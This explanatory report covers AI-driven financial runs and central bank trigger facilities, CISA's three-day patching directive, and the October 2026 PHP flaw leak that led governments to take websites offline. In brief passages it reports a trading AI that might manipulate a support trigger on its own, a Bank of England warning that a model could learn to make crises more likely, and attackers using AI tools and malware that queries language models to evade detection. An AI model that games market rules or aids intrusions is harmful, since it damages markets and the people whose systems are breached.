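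World Commerce Review's *The one-in-a-thousand-day problem* describes a bank's treasury, the department that manages its cash. When its AI detects trouble, the treasury can either lend to others at a good profit or hold on to the cash. If many treasuries hold on to their cash at once, the borrowers who relied on them run short. The title refers to the rare day when a bank stops pursuing profit and tries only to survive. An AI trained mostly on the other 999 days has little data on how its competitors behave in a panic.

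The program that sold 75,000 contracts in 2010 followed one fixed rule, and people had already decided to sell. High-frequency traders were reacting in milliseconds long before today's language models, so AI can save little time in trading. Current AI could instead take over slower decisions, such as whether to renew a loan, move a company's deposits or cut off a borrower after reading the news. The more worrying crisis would therefore resemble the run on Silicon Valley Bank more than the crash of 2010. It might start when many firms using similar models make the same decision at once.

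Danielsson and Uthemann also say that AI could stabilise markets, depending on how severe the shock is and what goals the AI's owners set. A system that correctly judges a rumour to be false might keep lending when a frightened human would stop. The claim about minutes is a forecast based on economic reasoning, not a measurement. The run on Silicon Valley Bank shows how fast a run can spread when depositors have phones and group chats, but not how much faster AI would make it. Some limits would remain, since banks can cap the size of automated transfers and large payments between US banks still stop at weekends.

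Official bodies share the concern but have been more cautious about timing. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI in trading could lead firms to take similar positions and sell together under stress. It added that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across countries, reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and other authorities for waiting to see what happened, and called for stress tests built around an AI-driven shock.

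### Support that opens automatically

A central bank that needs a weekend to agree on support would be too late in a crisis that lasts an hour. Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks set up, in advance, facilities that open as soon as a stated condition is met. For instance, a central bank might commit to lend against government bonds whenever their price falls by a certain amount in a day.

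Such a facility could prevent some crises without lending anything. Investors who know that a market will close after a 7% fall have a reason to sell early, but they have less reason to sell if they know that the central bank will lend or buy at that point. A trading program would also gain nothing from a strategy that profits only if prices fall further. Deposit insurance works in the same way, because insured depositors don't need to rush to withdraw their money.

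The most common objection is moral hazard. A bank that can count on support may keep less cash and take more risk. Traders could also exploit a known trigger. If the central bank buys bonds after a 7% fall and the price is down 6.5%, a large trader might sell enough to reach 7% and then profit from the purchases. An AI system could discover this strategy without anyone asking it to. The trigger would also start purchases when prices fall because of real losses rather than panic, and the public might then end up owning bad assets.

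Central banks can reduce these risks by charging a high interest rate, accepting only safe assets and lending less than those assets are worth. They could also make the trigger harder to manipulate by basing it on several measures or keeping the exact threshold secret, but secrecy would weaken the reassurance that is supposed to stop people from withdrawing their money. A facility with bonds already pledged to it could have paid Silicon Valley Bank's depositors more quickly while officials decided what to do, though no terms would have saved the bank's shareholders.

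In January 2025 the Bank of England opened a facility that lets pension funds and insurers sign up in advance to borrow against British government bonds, so the contracts and eligibility checks are finished before a crisis starts. Bank officials still decide when to activate it. Their discretion protects against firms exploiting the facility and against needless lending. If officials can decide within an hour, the facility may be fast enough for a crisis that unfolds over a day, but it would not be fast enough for one that unfolds in minutes.

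## The US order to patch critical software flaws in three days

On 10 June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to fix their most dangerous software flaws within three days. Under the previous rule they usually had two weeks. Like the rules for automatic trading halts on stock exchanges, the order authorises a procedure in advance, which applies when a flaw meets the stated criteria.

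A three-day deadline should help against attackers who learn about a flaw from its patch. It can't stop attackers who found the flaw before the patch was released, and most organisations take weeks to finish patching.

### How a flaw becomes an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what its designers meant to prevent, such as reading other people's files. A researcher who finds one usually tells the software's maker privately, and the maker publishes a fix (a *patch*) with a description of the flaw. An attacker needs an *exploit*, a working method of using the flaw, and then has to find computers that still have the flaw.

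Publishing a fix helps attackers as well as defenders. IPinfo, a company that maps the internet, explains in its study *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) that attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. The days after a fix is released are therefore some of the riskiest for anyone who hasn't installed it.

Sometimes an attacker discovers a flaw before anyone else. Security specialists call such a flaw a *zero-day* because the software's maker has had no days to fix it. The attacks then come before the flaw is disclosed and fixed, so no deadline for installing patches can prevent them.

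AI has most visibly sped up the discovery of software flaws. According to IPinfo, the US National Vulnerability Database published more than 17,000 new flaws in each of October and November 2026, about four times the monthly average for 2025. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, says it now finds several a week in software where it used to find a few a year. The database's totals don't measure AI's share because they include flaws that people found without it, but every new flaw gives defenders another fix to install.

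There is less evidence about the later steps. Project Zero says AI has also made attackers faster at exploiting flaws. But during the October emergency over a serious flaw in the web programming language PHP, the security company CrowdStrike said attackers still had to adapt published sample code to each target's version and setup, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*.

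*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes malicious programs that try to avoid detection by querying language models while they run. Another program uses AI tools it finds on the victim's computer to search for configuration files. Jurgen Kutscher runs the consulting arm of Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins. Despite these examples, he doesn't consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches, and he attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. His view is good evidence about 2025 but much weaker evidence about late 2026, after a year of more capable models.

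### What "minus seven days" measures

*Time to exploit* is the time between the publication of a flaw, or its fix, and the flaw's first use in an attack. It is negative if the attack comes first. Kutscher gives an estimated mean of −7 days and infers that attackers routinely strike before a patch exists.

They may well do so, but the mean can't establish it. Suppose attackers first use nine flaws three days after their fixes come out, and a tenth flaw 97 days before its fix. The mean is −7 days:

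(9 × 3 − 97) / 10 = −7

But the median is +3 days, and a defender who installed every fix within two days would have been in time for nine of the ten. To know how often patching comes too late, a government needs the share of flaws that attackers used before the fix, rather than the attackers' average lead.

In the *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from the security vendor Rapid7, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. The mean is probably so much higher because attackers began exploiting a few flaws long after publication. Unlike Mandiant, Rapid7 counts until CISA adds the flaw to its public catalogue of flaws known to be under attack. This usually happens some time after the first attack, so Rapid7's 5 days and Mandiant's −7 don't contradict each other.

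Both figures also exclude flaws that nobody has attacked, because these have no time-to-exploit to measure. Rapid7 puts the share of disclosed flaws with confirmed exploitation at 0.8% in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. The averages therefore cover only the small share of flaws known to have been exploited. The metrics in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) come from the company's own investigations of targeted attacks, whose victims may not be typical.

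Better investigation could make attackers look faster. If investigators discover that an espionage campaign used a flaw for a year before it was disclosed, they add a value of about −365 days to the data, which lowers the mean even if attackers haven't sped up. Attackers can also look faster in recent years because the figures don't yet include flaws published last year that will first be used next year.

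Even if Mandiant's figures are accurate, most of the shortening happened before AI could do much hacking on its own. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, to 5 days in 2023, according to an earlier Mandiant analysis. That accounts for 58 days of the 70-day fall between 2018 and 2025.

*CISA Tells US Agencies to Fix Security Bugs* (2026) quotes the agency's 2021 estimate that attackers used 42% of known exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, half within two days and three quarters within 28. A three-day deadline, counted from disclosure, would already have come too late for at least half of those flaws.

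Criminals have also saved time by dividing the work, with some groups breaking into networks and then handing over access to others who carry out the extortion. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The groups that break in now often install their partners' preferred software during the first infection, which requires planning but not AI.

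### The four criteria and the deadlines

CISA's stated reason for the order is cautious. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the binding operational directive itself, warns that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and its exploitation. It covers civilian agencies but not national security systems, and it sets deadlines according to four questions:

- Can people outside the agency reach the system over a public network?
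- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attack give partial or total control of the system?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every numbered flaw, so each agency only has to work out whether its own system is exposed. This should help agencies understand the threat faster, provided they know what equipment they have. The directive therefore also requires them to identify and tag everything that outsiders can reach.

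CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each of the 16 combinations of answers, which lead to five outcomes.

| Deadline | Flaws in CISA's catalogue | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days and a forensic check | Total control, if the system is exposed or the attack can be automated | None |
| 3 days | Partial control, if the system is exposed and the attack can be automated | Total control, if the system is exposed and the attack can be automated |
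| 14 days | All others | Exposed system, with either an automated attack or total control but not both |
| 60 days | None | Exposed system with neither of these, or an automated attack on a system that isn't exposed |
| Next major upgrade | None | System not exposed and attack not automated |

Any flaw that meets at least three of the criteria must be fixed within three days. The tier with the longest deadline matters too, because staff who rush one repair have to put off another. CISA studied one large agency and found that 1% of its flaws needed fixing in three days, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

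The forensic check is needed because attackers may have got in before the flaw was patched. CISA warns that "applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor", as quoted in The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. The recommended schedule starts when CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

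| Hours after listing | Recommended work |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Decide whether the flaw calls for a check, call in the response team and set up communications that don't use the suspect network |
| 2–24 | Save the contents of computer memory and other evidence, then install the fix |
| 6–24 | Begin to contain affected systems |
| 24–48 | Look for signs of intruders, stolen data and hidden ways back in |
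| 48–72 | Write a report and decide whether to escalate |

On the first day, a team has to decide whether to patch the flaw or save evidence of a possible break-in first. Restarting a computer to complete an update can erase traces of an attacker from its memory, so a team that patches first may never learn whether someone broke in. But saving the evidence first leaves the flaw open for longer.

### Why three days and not one

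The directive combines and updates two earlier ones, according to CISA (2026). The 2019 directive gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days for the next most serious. The 2021 directive created the catalogue and usually allowed two weeks for newly listed flaws. It required agencies to report their progress but didn't penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

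Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said CISA had rejected a 24-hour deadline because it wanted one that agencies could meet, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. So the three-day deadline reflects how fast agencies can work rather than how fast attackers do. CISA did give agencies one day to fix the "Citrix Bleed 2" flaw in July 2025, but that order concerned a single product. It is much harder to promise the same speed for every urgent flaw in more than a hundred agencies.

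Some outsiders doubt that even three days is realistic. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" and expected three-day deadlines to be frequent, CyberScoop reports. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

Beardsley seems to have been right about the frequency. Between 13 and 30 October, CISA gave agencies three days to fix at least eight flaws. Fixes for four of them, in products from Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and the backup company Ahsay, were due on Saturday 17 October, according to Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026). The deadlines run in calendar days, so when CISA lists a flaw on a Friday, two of the three days fall on the weekend.

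More discoveries would also make the urgent repairs overlap. Suppose an agency uses the software affected by a tenth of all new flaws, and 1% of those need fixing in three days. At the 2025 rate of 4,000 new flaws a month, it would face 4 urgent repairs a month. At 17,000 a month, it would face 17, with between one and two open on an average day. The 1% comes from a single agency, so the true number of urgent repairs could be much higher or lower.

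The three-day period can also begin after attackers have had time to study the fix. The PHP fix came out on 21 October, but CISA did not list the flaw until 26 October. That made the repair due on 29 October, eight days after attackers could start comparing the old and new code. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA counts failed attempts as active exploitation, so it can list a flaw before any break-in succeeds. This starts the deadline earlier, but it also means some urgent work goes to attacks that haven't succeeded.

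Australia starts counting sooner, from the release of a fix. The November 2023 version of the Essential Eight, the government cyber agency's security standards, called for repairs to internet-facing services within 48 hours if the software's maker rated the flaw critical or a working exploit existed. By that standard, a critical flaw fixed on 21 October would be due for repair on 23 October, six days before the American deadline. The US table can also set a three-day deadline before any known attack, but only if an attacker could automate the attack and gain total control of an exposed system.

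Neither rule can prevent an attack through a flaw that has no fix yet, as an attack on remote-access equipment made by Ivanti showed. In the first week of October, the security firm Volexity observed an intruder break into a fully patched device by combining three flaws. SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list* reports that CISA listed one of them on 13 October, with a deadline three days later, but that the flaw the intruder used to gain higher privileges had no fix yet. CISA listed that flaw on 30 October, with a deadline of 2 November, according to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026). An agency that met every deadline would still have fixed the last urgent flaw about four weeks after the first known attack. The forensic check was more useful here than fast patching, but it had to go beyond Ivanti's own scanning tool, which the intruder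 could evade.

### How long repairs take

Agencies had to revise their procedures within 60 days and meet the new deadlines within 180, by 7 December 2026. CISA was already setting three-day deadlines in October, but there don't seem to be any public figures on how many agencies met them. IT Brew's *PHP raises questions on how (and when) to patch* reports that some federal agencies were slow to install the PHP fix, and Greig found it unclear how many federal systems use PHP.

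CISA officials quoted by CyberScoop cite Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that organisations in general fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full repair rose to 43 days, about 14 times the new three-day deadline. That median probably leaves out the flaws that were never fully fixed, in which case the typical delay is even longer. But a full repair means fixing every affected machine, so an organisation may have protected its most exposed systems much earlier.

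How quickly software gets patched seems to depend largely on who installs the patch. IPinfo followed 87,865 live websites after the PHP fix and checked which PHP version each reported.

| Who installs the update | Fixed after 2 days | Fixed after 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company, on five selected networks | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| The server's owner, on four cloud providers | 12.5% | 22.7% |

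These are minimum figures, because some servers install a fix without changing the version number they report. But hidden fixes are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Two thirds of the cloud sites were at least four releases behind before the flaw became known, so many of their owners had probably stopped paying attention. Those owners wouldn't notice a shorter deadline, but a host that updates thousands of sites at once doesn't need them to do anything.

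Federal agencies have old systems that contractors run and that nobody has fully mapped. Nabil Hannan of the security firm NetSPI told IT Brew that part of the delay comes from finding where PHP is in use. With an inventory made in advance, agencies would not have to spend part of the three days searching. Contracts that require suppliers to install urgent fixes without waiting for a new instruction would also save time, and the directive tells agencies to review their contracts with this in mind.

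IPinfo also found a deadline that worked. Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting a security certificate from 27 October, and within a week the share of 643 US university web addresses still relying on it fell from 88% to 9%. Universities that missed the date risked their sites not working properly in Chrome. An agency that leaves a flaw open sees no effect until somebody breaks in, so it has less reason to hurry.

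### When a quick patch does harm

Staff normally test a patch to make sure that other programs still run, and skipping the tests can itself cause a crisis. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. The update added detection rules rather than repairing a flaw, but it reached customers automatically and almost all at once, as an emergency patch might. In November 2026 the US Director of National Intelligence said that patching had kept some systems from restarting during an outage at the National Security Agency, according to IPinfo.

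Whether to test first depends on the chance of an attack in the meantime. Suppose two days of testing would cut the risk that a patch breaks the system from 5% to 1%, and that a break-in would cost ten times as much as a broken system. If *p* is the chance of a break-in during those two days, the agency should patch at once when:

10*p* > 0.05 − 0.01

That is true whenever *p* is above 0.4%. An exposed server under automated attack could easily exceed that, while an internal machine that nobody is attacking probably wouldn't. If an outage would do as much harm as a break-in, as it might for a system that dispatches ambulances, the agency should test first unless *p* is above 4%. These numbers are invented, but they support CISA's decision to set several deadlines instead of one. Agencies can also reduce the risk by patching a few machines first and the rest some hours later.

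### Disconnecting first and patching later

KSL's *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* reports that agencies may fix a vulnerable system, disable it or remove it from the internet within the three days. Disconnecting a system is often faster than repairing it and easy to reverse. It works even when no patch exists, a case that CISA's guidance doesn't address, according to Wiley Rein's alert.

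Taking a system offline doesn't always extend the deadline, though. In CERT/CC's table, it can extend the deadline from 3 days to 60 if nobody has yet attacked the flaw. But if the flaw is in CISA's catalogue, and an attacker could automate the attack and gain total control, the deadline stays at 3 days and the agency still has to check for intruders. That is sensible, because an intruder who got in earlier may have already moved to another machine.

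The disruption caused by isolating a system depends on what the system does. Among the flaws due to be patched by 17 October, the one in Palo Alto Networks' firewalls affected the page that administrators use to change settings. An agency could limit that page to trusted internal addresses and leave the firewall running. But the flaw in Cisco's email gateway let attackers in through an email attachment, so cutting off the gateway would also have cut off outside email.

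Some owners disconnect equipment without being ordered to. After attackers tampered with refrigeration systems in French supermarkets in October, the number of control panels of the affected brand that IPinfo could reach in France fell from 1,324 to 131 within about a month, because owners took them offline instead of updating them. Few of those panels probably needed to be on the public internet, and an agency that finds such equipment in advance can disconnect it before a flaw is found.

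The case for automatic isolation, in which software disconnects a machine as soon as it detects an attack, is strongest inside a network. If one criminal group can pass its access to another in 22 seconds, no manager will approve a response in time. But the software has to detect the intruder first. Kutscher reports that the median time between a break-in and its detection rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, and that in espionage cases it was 122 days. Without better detection, automatic isolation would often start two weeks or more after the break-in.

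A false alarm also does more harm on some machines than on others. Cutting off one employee's laptop by mistake wastes an afternoon, but cutting off an agency's remote-access equipment could lock out the engineers who have to repair it. Attackers could also fake an attack so that the software shuts down a service. An agency could therefore let software disconnect laptops and exposed settings pages automatically, while a duty officer with authority to act at once decides about email, remote access and emergency services.

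## The PHP flaws of October 2026: governments take their websites offline

On 21 October 2026 governments in Europe and elsewhere took many of their websites offline, although nobody had confirmed a break-in. They feared attacks through two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites. News of the flaws had leaked the day before, when no fix was available, so for most of a day taking sites offline was the only complete protection.

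### One language under many governments

PHP is a free programming language that web servers can use to put a page together when someone opens it. It runs roughly 75% of the websites whose programming language outsiders can identify, according to The Business Times' *Government websites in Europe go dark as software flaw sparks security scramble*, though other reports put the share nearer 70%. A lot of other software, including some firewall software, contains PHP with no obvious sign of it, so an agency can depend on PHP without knowing.

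Governments also share suppliers. More than a hundred Dutch municipalities, provinces and water authorities publish their meeting papers through one platform, NotuBiz, which went offline on 21 October, according to Omroep Archipel's *Websites van gemeenten offline vanwege beveiligingsrisico's* (2026). In Denmark, one company that provides IT to municipalities shut down the school communication platform nationwide.

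### From a first sign to an emergency

In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP's source code for Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. According to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), the auditors concentrated on the most critical parts because the budget was limited. A developer who was fixing the flaws they had found noticed the first signs of another problem.

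@IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) explains why PHP's security team then left it unrepaired for about two years. Nobody had found a way to attack it, and other faults looked more urgent. Every possible repair had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs or making websites easier to crash. The team wanted a consensus but couldn't reach one. The PHP Foundation, which pays developers to work on the language, later called the delay a "structural failure". The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026).

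The security company Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026, with funding from OpenAI and help from its model GPT-5.6 Sol. Twelve days later, Calif reported that an attacker could use the problem to run commands on a server without logging in. Wiz, a Google-owned security firm that also found the flaws with AI, said that proving such an attack possible was "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve", as quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

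That is good evidence that AI helped, but it doesn't show how much. Quarkslab had a broader task and wasn't looking for this one attack. Daniel Card, a security consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, says a person at Calif decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

The table follows the PHP Foundation's account up to the fix and adds what others reported about defences and attacks. Times are in UTC, which was one hour behind London that week.

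| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A developer notices the first signs of the problem |
| 11 August 2026 | Calif and OpenAI separately report its cause, and the repair becomes PHP's top priority |
| 24 August and 18 September | Wiz, then OpenAI, report further ways to attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' official numbers spread on a public forum and social media |
| 19:30 | PHP's security team gives notice that a fix is coming |
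| About 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 03:02 | The web security company Cloudflare starts blocking known forms of the attack for its customers |
| 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard releases repaired software early, so attackers can study the fix |
| 09:45 | Finland starts blocking public traffic to government systems |
| 14:00 | PHP publishes the fix |
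| 23–24 October | Attackers take over 25 firewalls and related servers |
| 30 October | Attacks on a second maker's security equipment begin |

Reports disagree about when the PHP team had planned to publish the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* gives 21 October. But according to the Foundation's account, summarised in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), the team had planned the release for 22 October at 14:00 and brought it forward by a day because of the leak. The 21 October date probably comes from the notice of 20 October, which gave only the new time. The anonymous forum post that started the leak apparently gave the correct original date but exaggerated the flaws' severity.

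### Ten weeks for the developers, 23 hours for everyone else

PHP's developers took 71 days to fix the flaws reported on 11 August. They needed much of that time because new ways to attack kept emerging and a faulty fix could have broken websites everywhere. They also had to give the companies that package PHP for Linux time to prepare. Since July, the security team had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

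Most governments seem to have learned of the flaws only from the leak, 23 hours before the fix. PHP's notice came 18 and a half hours before the fix. The response window had been open since 2024, but delays inside one small organisation, not caused by any attacker, used up most of it. The Foundation plans to let its security team decide by majority and to involve its leaders sooner in difficult cases, according to Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů*. That could save months on the next repair, but it wouldn't give governments more time after a leak.

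Telling governments in August would have given them ten weeks to prepare, but more people could then have leaked the secret. Calif and Chainguard had legitimate access, and both still gave attackers useful information too early. Early notice let Cloudflare work on its defences from the beginning of October, according to Dutchcowboys (2026).

Some attackers may have known about the flaws before the leak. Amazon saw its first attack attempts four days before the fix, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). The Foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, said no exploitation had been reported before the fix. Both accounts can be right if the early attempts failed.

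### Who decided to disconnect

Finland's response was the most centralised. Valtori, which runs the government's IT, began blocking public internet traffic to state systems at 12:45 local time, just over four hours before the fix, according to Helsinki Times' *Government websites shut down in Finland over critical security flaws*. One decision by Valtori could cut off many agencies at once while their internal traffic continued. But the block started almost 14 hours after Calif's video appeared, which would have been too late if somebody had turned the video into a working attack overnight. A procedure agreed in advance could have let the staff on duty act that evening.

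France's Interior Ministry closed local government websites at the request of the national cybersecurity agency, according to Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). It did so before the fix was released.

Dutch organisations seem to have decided individually whether to take their websites offline. Several followed the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, which took its own site offline as a precaution. Logius, the agency that runs much of the country's digital government, closed the websites of DigiD, the national login service, and MijnOverheid, where citizens see their official records. People could still use DigiD's login screen on other sites throughout the day, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Website DigiD weer toegankelijk*, although some reports said that DigiD itself had gone offline.

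Britain and the United States relied on advice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking a system offline if they couldn't repair it right away. The US National Security Agency told them to install the fix immediately or disconnect, but issued this warning only shortly before the fix, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*. CISA did not set its deadline for PHP until 26 October.

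Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, issued an alert before any fix existed, which is unusual. It told administrators to watch their PHP systems and prepare to update, according to iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026). A spokesperson for the cybersecurity minister said some government sites were unavailable while staff worked to reduce the risk. Information Age (2026) found that several were still down on Thursday morning.

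| Country | What stopped | When it returned |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Sites of the land survey, national archives and defence forces; parts of the health and tax services | Health records first, other services later |
| France | Local government sites, including one for the Paris police | Not reported |
| Netherlands | Sites of parliament, the cyber agency, MijnOverheid and DigiD | DigiD and most other Logius sites the same day |
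| Australia | Sites of the cyber agency, the statistics bureau and the jobs agency | Statistics and jobs sites on Thursday |
| Britain | Council sites in Edinburgh, Bristol and Oxford; the Metropolitan Police site | Not reported |
| United States | No general federal shutdown reported | Not applicable |

Finland's broad block may have slowed its recovery, because Valtori wanted to check each service before reconnecting it. Life.ru's *Цифровой блэкаут в Финляндии* says that full restoration could take weeks. But Life.ru is a Russian news site relaying a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, so the estimate needs better confirmation.

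Estonia kept its important government sites online. An official at its information system authority said extra protection had been in place nine hours before the fix came out, according to ERR's *Mitu riiki sulges turvaaukude tõttu valitsusasutuste veebilehed*. He expected tens of thousands of other servers in Estonia to be vulnerable. He knew of no break-ins in the country, but that can't show how well the protection worked, because Finland and the Netherlands had found none either.

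The Dutch and Australian cyber agencies took down the websites that carried their guidance, so administrators had to find official instructions on social media or in the news. An agency could avoid this by keeping a plain copy of its emergency advice on a server that doesn't share software with its main site. Telephone numbers and mailing lists would also help if the agency collected them beforehand.

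### When to disconnect before an attack

Disconnecting a website has a certain cost, while the break-in it prevents may never happen. A simple test compares the two. If *p* is the probability of harm without action, *C* is the cost of acting and *L* is the loss that acting would avoid, a government should act early when:

*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose a day offline would cost a tax agency 2 million euros, and a break-in would cost 50 million. The agency should disconnect if the chance of a break-in is above 2/50, or 4%. At 10%, staying online would cost 5 million euros on average, which is more than the 2 million for a day offline. At 1%, it would cost only half a million on average, so the agency should keep the site running and install the fix when it comes.

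The relevant probability is that of a break-in during the time the site would be offline. A site might have a 30% chance of a break-in over the next year and still have far less than a 4% chance before tomorrow evening. A longer outage also costs more. If the agency needed ten days to reconnect, at 2 million euros a day, the threshold would rise from 4% to 40%. So a government that can restore its services quickly can justify disconnecting on weaker evidence.

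Filters also change the calculation. If a filter like Cloudflare's cut the chance of a break-in from 10% to 2%, the agency would do better to stay online. Estonia's decision makes sense by that reasoning if its protection worked about as well as officials believed. PHP's developers were more cautious, warning in their *News Archive* (2026) that only the update was a complete solution.

Whether to take a site offline depends more on what the service does than on how well known it is. The Dutch security expert Bert Hubert said in EenVandaag's *Lek in programmeertaal PHP* that a shoe shop can close its site without much harm because customers will buy their shoes another day, whereas patients need a hospital's site to make appointments. If an outage cost the hospital 10 million euros and a break-in 50 million, it should stay online unless the chance of a break-in was above 20%. Money is a poor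 measure of a missed appointment or a stolen medical record, so officials would have to decide how much weight to give these harms before a crisis.

The decision to disconnect was reasonable for many sites given what officials knew on the morning of 21 October. A video of a working attack was circulating, Cloudflare was reporting attempts, and Chainguard had released software that attackers could study. The fix was only hours away, which kept the expected losses from disconnecting low. A 4% chance seems plausible under those conditions, although nobody could calculate the real figure. An outage is also easier to reverse than a theft of personal data.

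The case for taking a site offline was weaker if it held nothing sensitive and wasn't connected to any system that did. A break-in there might lead to little more than a defaced page, and taking the site down would do almost as much harm as the attackers could.

### Was the threat overblown?

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, predicted "a mass of incidents" when the fix came out. About three weeks later, ITPro reported millions of attack attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Card told ITPro that he had seen no intelligence suggesting mass exploitation. He thought the attack was much harder to carry out on real systems than in a laboratory, and that poor information had left people unable to judge their risk. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 pointed out that counts of exposed servers and attempted attacks give little indication of how many servers were compromised.

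Disconnecting or repairing systems probably protected some government sites, but it can't explain most of the low number of successful attacks. The internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 50 million exposed servers and found over half of them still unrepaired a month later, according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). If the attack had been easy, there should have been many more victims among those 25 million or more servers. The count may be too high, because Beek says outside scans erred in both directions, and filters may have protected some of the servers. But both effects would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

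Many sites were offline for only hours. Barron said on the afternoon of 21 October that there was still no evidence of a working attack in circulation. The first confirmed break-ins came two days later, when most of the Dutch sites were already back online. The shutdowns therefore probably stopped few attacks before the fix existed, but they did give administrators time to install it without leaving their systems exposed.

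The number of victims may still rise. An intruder could have stolen passwords without leaving obvious traces, and installing the fix afterwards wouldn't make those passwords safe. Mandiant's median time to detect espionage is 122 days, so an October break-in would typically be discovered in February 2027. This delay is a reason to look for intruders, although it isn't evidence that there are any.

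### The attackers went after firewalls

The best-documented attacks targeted firewalls rather than public websites. The security company Dream found that a suspected Chinese group had broken into Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and had reached the internal network of an organisation linked to the US government. Palo Alto Networks verified the findings on 29 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*. The break-ins happened on 23 and 24 October, so CISA's order of 26 October came too late to prevent them. On 28 October, CISA also set a 31 October deadline for addressing a Linux flaw that the group had used alongside PHP, and required a check for intruders, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026).

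Dream also found signs that the group had used AI tools, including Claude Code and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Once ready, the attack took less than 15 minutes from the first connection to lasting control of a device. AI may have shortened the preparation, but Dream's evidence doesn't show by how much.

The campaign provides real numbers for the cost test. The group found about 19,000 firewalls reachable from the internet, picked 240 vulnerable ones and broke into 24, according to Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*. An owner who knew only that its firewall was among the 19,000 faced about a 0.13% chance of a break-in by this group, while the owner of one of the 240 faced a 10% chance. With a threshold of 4%, only the second owner should have disconnected. Neither could have known the odds beforehand, but an agency that foreign spies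 are likely to single out has good reason to assume the higher figure.

A cheaper option was to block outsiders from the firewalls' settings pages, which the attackers used to get in. If that cost 20,000 euros and a break-in cost 50 million, it would be worth doing whenever the chance of a break-in was above 0.04%. Even the owner facing a 0.13% chance should have done it, preferably long before October. Governments took down their visible websites, but some overlooked the PHP inside their security equipment.

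Check Point, another maker of security equipment, reported attacks on its devices from 30 October, some of them using destructive tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). On 19 November PHP published fixes for 18 more flaws. Seven were critical, but attackers could use the flaws only against unusual setups. An agency that disconnected for every flaw labelled "critical" would spend 2 million euros each time for very little protection.

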